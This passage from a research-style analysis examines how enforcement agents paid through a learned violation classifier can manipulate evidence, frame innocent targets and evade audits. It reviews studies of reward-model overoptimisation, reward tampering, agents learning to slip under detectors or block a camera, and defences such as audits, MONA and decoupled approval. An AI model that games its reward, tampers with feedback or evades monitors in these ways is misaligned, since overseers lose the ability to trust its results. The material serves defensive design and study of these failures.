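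But the panels still rewarded tricks that every member scored highly. When the researchers trained an assistant against five reward models from different pretrained networks, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Training against a panel also doubled the length of summaries.

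*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar limit in mathematics. Training against several evaluators gave a smoother reward than training against one, and accuracy improved at first. But with longer training, the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator.

These panels mostly averaged scores, whereas requiring two detectors to agree lets either one block payment. The closest equivalent is to use the lowest score in the panel. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this generally did worse than the other methods they tried. In Afrin and Shihab's test, using the lowest score selected answers about as good as those selected by averaging, but overstated their quality more. The agents in these studies did not manipulate evidence about somebody else, so the numbers can't be applied to enforcers.

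### Measuring exploitation from outside

A held-out detector can reveal when an agent's reward no longer reflects what the designer wanted. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised answers for the proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

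The gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. When the proxy simply picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at a/b. The researchers fitted this curve with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

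Larger proxies and more labels reduced the decline. A larger policy did not make it worse, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, so the curve might not hold for agents that do.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much extra labels help. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with

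√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the divergence that the labels can support, and raises the achievable improvement by about 41%. If norm classifiers behave similarly, a designer would need far more labelled scenes to keep up with enforcers that train for longer.

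In a newer case, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three judges that had no effect on training. The model trained with the weak verifier kept earning more reward, but the panel's scores for it levelled off. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

A held-out detector can be slow because it can judge a small sample after the event. *No Free Checker* compares about 150 robot verifiers and finds that verdicts that take fewer resources to produce, come earlier or come more often are generally weaker evidence of whether the robot did its task. A designer can therefore use a slower and more careful detector for measurement than for reward.

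But the held-out detector makes mistakes too. Suppose it rejects 30% of paid sanctions, and that in ordinary tests it clears 98% of innocent targets and 10% of guilty ones. Correcting for these errors suggests that 23% of the paid sanctions hit innocent targets. If the enforcers' manipulation also fools the held-out detector half the time, the same 30% rejection rate would imply that about half of the paid sanctions hit innocent targets.

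The detectors' verdicts alone are not enough to determine which estimate is right. Afrin and Shihab prove this for judges that give scores. If every judge makes the same error on an answer, it can receive the same scores as a better answer judged correctly. Judges may therefore agree closely because they are all right or because they share an error. Distinguishing these cases requires an outside reference, such as a simulation's log of actions, or further assumptions about the errors.

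Another learned judge may be a poor substitute for that reference. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the measured quality of an answer depended heavily on the judge.

### How a held-out detector stops being held out

If the designer adds a held-out detector to the reward, enforcers can learn its errors just as they learned the classifier's. Using its verdicts to penalize enforcers after an audit would also make it part of the reward.

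A held-out detector can lose its independence even if no agent ever sees its verdicts. Suppose a designer trains several populations and keeps the one with the fewest wrongful sanctions according to the held-out detector. In one population, 10% of paid sanctions are wrongful and the detector catches them all. In another, 20% are wrongful, but the enforcers' tricks fool the detector three quarters of the time, so it flags only 5%. The designer keeps the second, worse population, and so selects for enforcers that fool the held-out detector even though nobody rewarded them for doing so.

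Selection also makes chance errors look like success. If exactly 20% of paid sanctions were wrongful in each of 20 populations, and a detector judged a sample of 400 from each without error, sampling noise alone would make the lowest measured rate about 16%. An unbiased estimate for that population would require a fresh sample.

Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the bound on how much the winner's score overstates its quality grows slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Comparing 400 candidates instead of 20 raises the bound by about 41%.

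A designer who changes α, checks the held-out detector, adjusts the penalty, checks again, and stops when the score looks good is selecting settings by that score over several rounds. Using the detector's score to decide when to stop training has the same effect. Afrin and Shihab's bound extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the judges' errors remain equally well behaved conditional on the search's full history. It does not cover policies and judges that keep training in response to each other.

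A designer can still use a second detector for selection, but should then keep another detector, or a set of trusted labels, for the final measurement. The designer should consult that measurement rarely, and should use new cases to measure again after making a change because of it.

### Retraining on the cases that enforcers produce

When an enforcer finds a scene that fools the classifier, the designer can add the scene to the training data with the correct label. VICE's shortcut of treating every visited state as a negative example would label real violations as innocent here. In the earlier example with 5% violations, the classifier flagged 450 guilty and 190 innocent targets. Labelling all 640 scenes innocent would make 70% of the new labels wrong, and the classifier would gradually learn to ignore real violations.

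The designer therefore needs trusted labels for at least a sample. When Singh and colleagues asked for labels on the highest-scoring states, they needed only 25 for a robot that learned to push a mug in about 6,200 steps.

Many of the highest scores from a norm classifier (A) may belong to real violations. A second detector (B) could help find the mistakes. If B is as accurate as A and its errors are independent, about 81% of the cases that A flags and B clears are false positives, compared with 30% of all the cases that A flags. But this sample leaves out innocent targets that both detectors flag. Afrin and Shihab also cite an earlier experiment with reward models in which choosing examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing part of the sample at random would cover errors that both detectors make and give an unbiased estimate of how common they are.

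Whoever labels the sample also needs more information than the image the classifier sees. A person who sees only a grey agent with fruit might label a hard-working planter a free-rider, which would train the classifier to make the same error the enforcer exploits. In a simulation, the label can come from the log of actions.

Freezing the classifier prevents enforcers from poisoning its training labels but leaves them a fixed set of errors to exploit. The feedback loop that Moya and colleagues identified arises with an unchanging verifier of this kind. Retraining on public sanctions would correct some errors but let enforcers supply false labels. If the designer labels the training scenes instead, enforcers can still influence which scenes are sampled but not how they are labeled. The designer would also have to keep old examples of violations in the training data so that the classifier can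 still detect violations that have become rare.

Gao and colleagues estimate what frequent retraining could gain. For reinforcement learning, they fit the gold score with d(a − b log d), where a and b again stand for fitted constants. If training covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, the predicted score is

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Going from one round to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. The formula assumes each new proxy is as good as the last and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test it over several rounds. An enforcer that discovers a new trick soon after each update could do better than the formula predicts.

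### A test with scripted innocent targets

A designer can test for manipulation directly by adding targets that a fixed program controls. The program makes them plant regularly and never break the rule, so they are innocent whatever any detector outputs. The designer then counts the sanctions against them that qualify for the verified-sanction reward, in populations trained with that reward and populations trained without it. In the populations trained without it, the same frozen classifier runs only to record which sanctions would have earned the reward.

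The raw counts would not be enough, because paid enforcers probably fire more often and spend more time near other agents, so they would hit more innocent targets even without manipulating anything. The designer should also record how often the classifier flags a scripted target while it is in range, whether or not anybody fires. A third set of populations, paid according to logged actions, would help distinguish hunting from manipulation.

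For example, the classifier might flag the scripted planters in 2% of frames in the unpaid populations, 3% in those paid according to the log and 12% in those paid according to the classifier. Hunting could explain the rise from 2% to 3%, but the rise to 12% would be hard to explain without manipulation. Each population should count as one observation, because its enforcers influence one another. With five populations in each set, there is a 1 in 252 probability that, by chance alone, every population paid according to the classifier would have a higher rate than every population paid according to the log.

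The test also needs scripted violators, because a population that never fired would never hit an innocent target. A scripted enforcer that circles planters until the classifier flags them would show whether the test can detect a known trick. If the scripted enforcer gets planters falsely flagged but trained enforcers show no increase in false flags, the classifier is exploitable but the trained enforcers did not learn to exploit it.

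Ye and Steinhardt use a similar design, counting wrongful removals with a judge that had no part in enforcement. That judge missed some violations, which creates uncertainty that scripted targets avoid.

They also behave more predictably than learning agents. If they appear only after training, tricks that worked on learning agents may fail on them. If they appear throughout training, enforcers may learn to recognise them and treat them differently. They would be less conspicuous if they replayed the movements of trained agents known from the log to be innocent, but a replayed agent cannot react when another agent blocks its path.

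The designer can't detect entrapment using a target that never breaks the rule, or label poisoning using a frozen classifier. To test for poisoning, the designer would have to let the classifier keep learning and have it repeatedly score a fixed set of innocent scenes. If those scores rose faster in populations that earn the verified-sanction reward than in those that don't, the reward would be making the labels worse, whether or not any enforcer had learned to poison them deliberately.

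## Audits, penalties and evidence the enforcer cannot influence

A designer who cannot stop enforcers from fooling the classifier may still be able to make doing so unprofitable. One way is to check some sanctions after paying for them and take back more than the reward when the target turns out to be innocent.

### Audits with repayment

Suppose an auditor checks a share *a* of paid sanctions and recognises a wrongful one with probability *d*. The enforcer then returns α and pays a further penalty L. Wrongful sanctions stop paying when

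ad(L + α) > α

With α = 1, a = 0.05 and d = 0.8, the enforcer loses L + 1 points in 4% of cases, so L must exceed 24. A smaller penalty can deter manipulation if the enforcer has to spend points on it. In the earlier example, where the enforcer spent 0.1 points on an attempt that raised the chance of a flag by 38 percentage points, an L of about 17.4 would be enough. But an enforcer that waits for the classifier's ordinary mistakes may lose almost nothing by waiting, so deterring it takes an L of nearly 24.

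The auditor will also reject some genuine sanctions. If it wrongly rejects 10% of those it checks, each genuine sanction loses 0.05 × 0.1 × 25 = 0.125 points in expectation. More frequent audits allow a smaller penalty but do not reduce this loss:

| Share of sanctions audited | L needed | Genuine sanctions penalised | Expected loss per genuine sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 1 in 200 | 0.125 |
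| 20% | 5.25 | 1 in 50 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 in 20 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 in 10 | 0.125 |

At the smallest penalty that deters, the loss is always αe/d, where *e* is the share of genuine sanctions that the auditor wrongly rejects. Only a more accurate auditor reduces the loss. If the enforcer's tricks also fooled the auditor half the time, d would fall to 0.4, L would have to rise to 49 and the loss would double.

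The penalty can discourage honest enforcers too. With L = 30, an enforcer loses 0.24 points on average for a wrongful sanction and earns 0.845 for a justified one, so punishing is worthwhile only if the target's probability of guilt is above about 22%. When violations made up 0.5% of conduct, only 18% of flagged targets were guilty. An honest enforcer that relied on the classifier would then score higher by not punishing anyone.

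### Can an agent learn from rare penalties?

Losing 25 points in 4% of cases is the same, on average, as losing 1.25 points in 80% of cases, but a reinforcement learner has to learn the average from experience. When the auditor checks 5% of sanctions, an enforcer has an even chance of imposing 17 wrongful sanctions in a row without being penalized, and each one reinforces the habit. The enforcer needs about 2,400 wrongful sanctions to estimate the average payoff to within 0.1 points (one standard error), compared with 25 if the auditor checks every sanction.

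Delays weaken the penalty further. At the CNM's discount factor, a deduction that arrives 100 steps after the shot must be 68 points instead of 25 to have the same effect. The designer could avoid this in training by assigning the deduction to the step on which the enforcer fired.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared frequent and rare audits of language models that were training against a learned reward model. For an audited answer, they replaced the reward with a score from more reliable models and deducted a fine if the original score was much too high. They varied the audit probability while keeping the expected fine constant. Rare audits with large fines barely improved on no audits. Raising the audit probability from 2% to 20% increased the trained models' win rate, as decided by separate judge models, by about 4 percentage points. More certain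 punishment may not be the only reason, because frequent audits also gave more answers a more accurate score.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied models that could pass a weak test of their code by cheating. A stronger test audited some of the passing answers. When an audit exposed a cheat, the model lost the reward and received an equal penalty. In one environment, with a random third of passing answers audited, 46% to 56% of all answers still involved cheating late in training. The audit condition predicts this failure, because with a = 0.33, a perfect auditor and L = α, the expected deduction is 0.66α, which is less than the reward of α.

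Under the same budget rule, the researchers then audited the problems with the fewest passing attempts first. Cheating fell to near zero within about ten training steps. Their training method compares attempts at the same problem and reinforces a success most when few others succeed, so these audits corrected the cheats that training would otherwise have strengthened most. Sanctions are not grouped this way, but a designer could perhaps start by auditing those whose rewards most exceeded what the enforcer's critic had predicted.

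Li and colleagues also show that a training method can limit the effect of a large penalty. Their method rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so in a group of 16, a single penalised answer never receives a training signal below −3.75, however large the penalty. As the penalty grows, the signals for the other 15 answers approach +0.25, including those for any cheats that the audit missed. In a second environment, a scheme that increased the penalty to make up for infrequent audits reduced cheating, but its models were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with the concentrated audits.

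Enforcers may also learn to evade the auditor. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained an agent that could tamper with its own reward signal, which the simulation stored as the distance between two blocks. They penalised the agent when a detector recognised tampering. The detector had caught every tampering episode by an agent trained without it. The agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. A detection rate d measured before training may therefore be far too optimistic.

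Auditing sanctions at random makes this kind of avoidance harder. Wang and colleagues found that random audits worked as well per audit as those triggered by a suspicious score. With triggered audits, slightly more training answers than expected scored just below the audit threshold. The researchers call this a first sign that models learn to evade a predictable rule.

A designer can also vary the audit rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a principal who sets a separate audit probability for each kind of report. The principal can impose a penalty made up of a share of the payment and a fixed fine, much like repayment plus L. If the auditor recognised only 40% of wrongful sanctions of one kind, checking 10% of them instead of 5% would keep the required L at 24.

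In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), the penalty is exclusion from future rounds, so agents with more future income to lose need fewer audits. Exclusion might be a weak penalty for a CNM enforcer. If the enforcer earned one point every 20 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 would make all its future enforcement income worth about 5 points. Excluding it from further payment would then deter wrongful sanctions only if the auditor checked more than about 21% of them.

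### Evidence from other sources

An auditor that sees only the enforcer's picture will probably repeat many of the classifier's mistakes. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine dash-cams that stream every sanctioning opportunity to a shared database, but this footage would come from the drivers who decide whether to honk. Other evidence would block some manipulations while giving somebody else a chance to cheat:

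| Evidence | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Who else could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent's view | Choosing a misleading angle | Framing | A witness that works with the enforcer or competes with the target |
| Pictures taken at random times | Waiting for a moment when the target looks guilty | Framing that lasts | Anyone who can predict or change the schedule |
| The target's own record | Misleading views and false appearances | Forced violations and entrapment | The target, by hiding its violations |
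| The enforcer's full history | Concealing its own part in framing | Looking away while the target works | Nobody new, but the enforcer still supplies the evidence |

The CNM's public record already contains pictures from other agents near the target. The designer could pay for a sanction only if the classifier also flagged a randomly chosen one of these pictures. But often no other agent would be close enough, so violators in empty parts of the orchard would escape punishment. Paying witnesses to come closer could encourage them to engineer observations too.

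Random timing would help the hard-working planter from the earlier example, which is grey 20% of the time. If the classifier used three pictures from random, well-separated moments and flagged an agent only when it was grey in at least two, it would flag the planter about 10% of the time. If the enforcer then recoloured nearby berries so that the planter was grey 56% of the time, the same test would flag it 58% of the time, slightly more often than a single random picture would.

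A record of the target's actions is reliable only if the target cannot edit it. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, the environment supplied the record. On a real road, the company that made the target car might keep the record, and it would have a reason to delete violations. An independent record-keeper would solve this problem only if neither the target's maker nor the enforcer's maker could influence it.

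The CNM's formal definition allows a full history of what the enforcer has seen and done, which could reveal that it had recoloured the berries around its target. But the enforcer could still stay away until the planting was over.

### Control incentives

To find out which evidence an agent has a reason to influence, a designer can draw a causal influence diagram. Its nodes represent the agent's decision, facts about the world and the agent's reward, and its arrows represent causal effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an *instrumental control incentive* on a fact X as a situation where, for every optimal policy,

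E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d. Here U is the reward under the optimal policy, and U(X_d) is the reward if the agent switched to d but the switch affected the reward only through X. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward.

In the diagram, such a chain links a CNM enforcer's movements to the picture, then to the verdict, and then to the reward. The enforcer may therefore have an incentive to influence the picture.

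Everitt and colleagues show how a designer could break a similar chain in a system that recommends posts. A system rewarded for clicks may gain by changing users' opinions so that their clicks are easier to predict. The designer could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences. The system would then have nothing to gain from changing users' opinions, though it would still benefit from choosing posts they like.

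Similarly, a designer could reward sanctions according to what the target did before the enforcer first came near it. The enforcer could still earn more by choosing guilty targets, but it could not change the evidence, which would be "uninfluenceable" in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. However, the record would soon be out of date. If the designer updated it, an enforcer that met the same neighbour repeatedly could frame that neighbour at one meeting and collect the reward for punishing it at the next.

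The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, or whether the agent would influence the evidence honestly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the second point about an agent whose conduct a person observes and can veto. A chain runs through the person's observation whether the agent behaves well or deceives them. Similarly, an enforcer influences the evidence whether it moves closer to get a clear picture or looks for a misleading angle.

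A designer can also weaken these incentives by changing how the agent learns. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to consider only the immediate reward for each action and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In one of the paper's games, an agent should push a single block into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. An agent with ordinary long-term training learned to block the camera and score twice, while the MONA agent did not.

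Under MONA, the reward for shooting would not reinforce an enforcer's earlier steps in circling a planter. But it would not reinforce chasing a free-rider either, so the overseer would have to recognise and approve useful pursuit. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes one step, such as firing when a planter happens to look guilty.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what the agent's actions achieve. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes in a loan-assessment task, the cheating returned. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested learned models as overseers in the camera game. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what the designer intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% in the published results for a perfect overseer. Training was very short (at most 3,072 steps), so the agents may have learned too little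 to cheat.

### Decoupled approval

In ordinary training, an agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, and that action may have corrupted the feedback. Uesato and colleagues propose *decoupled approval* to separate the two. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, *a*, and asks a supervisor to evaluate the other, *k*, called the query. It then learns only from the evaluation of k:

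θ ← θ + η d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)

where θ stands for the policy's weights, η is the size of the update, d̃ is the feedback the agent observes, and π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s.

Suppose that action a tampers with the feedback and adds 100 points to it. Because the query was chosen independently of the action, the extra points are just as likely to accompany any other query, so they do not favour tampering. The extra points cancel out exactly on average if the tampering adds the same amount to the feedback for every query.

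The researchers tested the method in a three-dimensional game about collecting apples, in which agents could corrupt their feedback by moving the blocks that stored it. The table gives averages over two random seeds for most agents:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
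| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval without decoupling removed most of the tampering. Agents trained this way considered only the approval for their current action, so they had no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper, but they still took those they came across. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and agents trained with policy gradients tampered only as often as an agent whose rewards were secure. The approval came from a network trained on the secure rewards, so the results do not show what would happen with a less accurate supervisor.

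Decoupling does not address the main problem with sanctions. When an enforcer finds a misleading view of a planter, the query "fire" looks better but the query "turn left" does not. The error therefore depends on the query, and the cancellation assumes that it doesn't. The CNM also classifies the image from before the shot, so the shot cannot change the result. Decoupled approval would help more if a shot could corrupt its own feedback, for instance by leaving a mark that made the target look like a violator.

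It might still make supervision less harmful, because a supervisor with access to the target's record could evaluate a proposed shot at an innocent agent without the enforcer firing it.

### Caps, cost-covering rewards and compensation

A designer could also cap each enforcer's income from sanctions. A cap of five points limits the enforcer to five paid sanctions when α = 1, but it works worst when violations are rare. In the earlier example with 5% violations, an honest enforcer would reach the cap after about 78 encounters. With 0.5% violations, it would need more than 200, while an enforcer that manipulated innocent targets would need only about 13 attempts. Lowering the cap when an independent estimate of the violation rate falls would leave less room for manipulation, but enforcers that reached the cap would have no further reward for punishing real violators.

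Another option is to set α just high enough to offset the points an enforcer loses by shooting. An enforcer then gains nothing by getting an innocent target flagged, and the manipulation itself leaves it worse off. But it also has no incentive to look for violators, which brings back the second-order free-rider problem. A small profit might be safe, because with the earlier figures, manipulation becomes worthwhile only when α exceeds the points lost per shot by more than about 0.26.

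The enforcer's profit on each shot is difficult to control because costs vary. If shots cost 0.5 points on average and the designer pays 0.6, an enforcer standing beside a planter might fire for 0.1 and keep 0.5. A payment that covers the average cost would therefore make the easiest targets the most profitable to shoot, and these may well be agents that stay in one place to work.

The designer could also give the penalty L to the wrongly punished target as compensation. At an audit rate of 5%, a target would receive 24 points in only 4% of cases, or 0.96 points on average. If an innocent agent lost less than that by being frozen, it could profit by looking guilty and getting itself sanctioned. If one company owned both the enforcer and the target, the penalty would stay within the company. The company would lose only the returned α, leaving it with an average profit of 0.96 points per wrongful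 sanction before subtracting the target's losses from the freeze. The designer would have to keep part of the penalty to prevent this.

Compensation could make audits more efficient if targets had to appeal to receive it. Suppose a successful appeal pays K and an unsuccessful one costs F. With the auditor's error rates above, an innocent target wins 80% of appeals and a guilty one wins 10%. On average, an innocent target gains by appealing if F is below 4K, and a guilty one loses if F is above K/9. A fee between K/9 and 4K would therefore make appeals worthwhile only for innocent targets, provided that targets know whether they broke the rule and neither side can influence the auditor's evidence.
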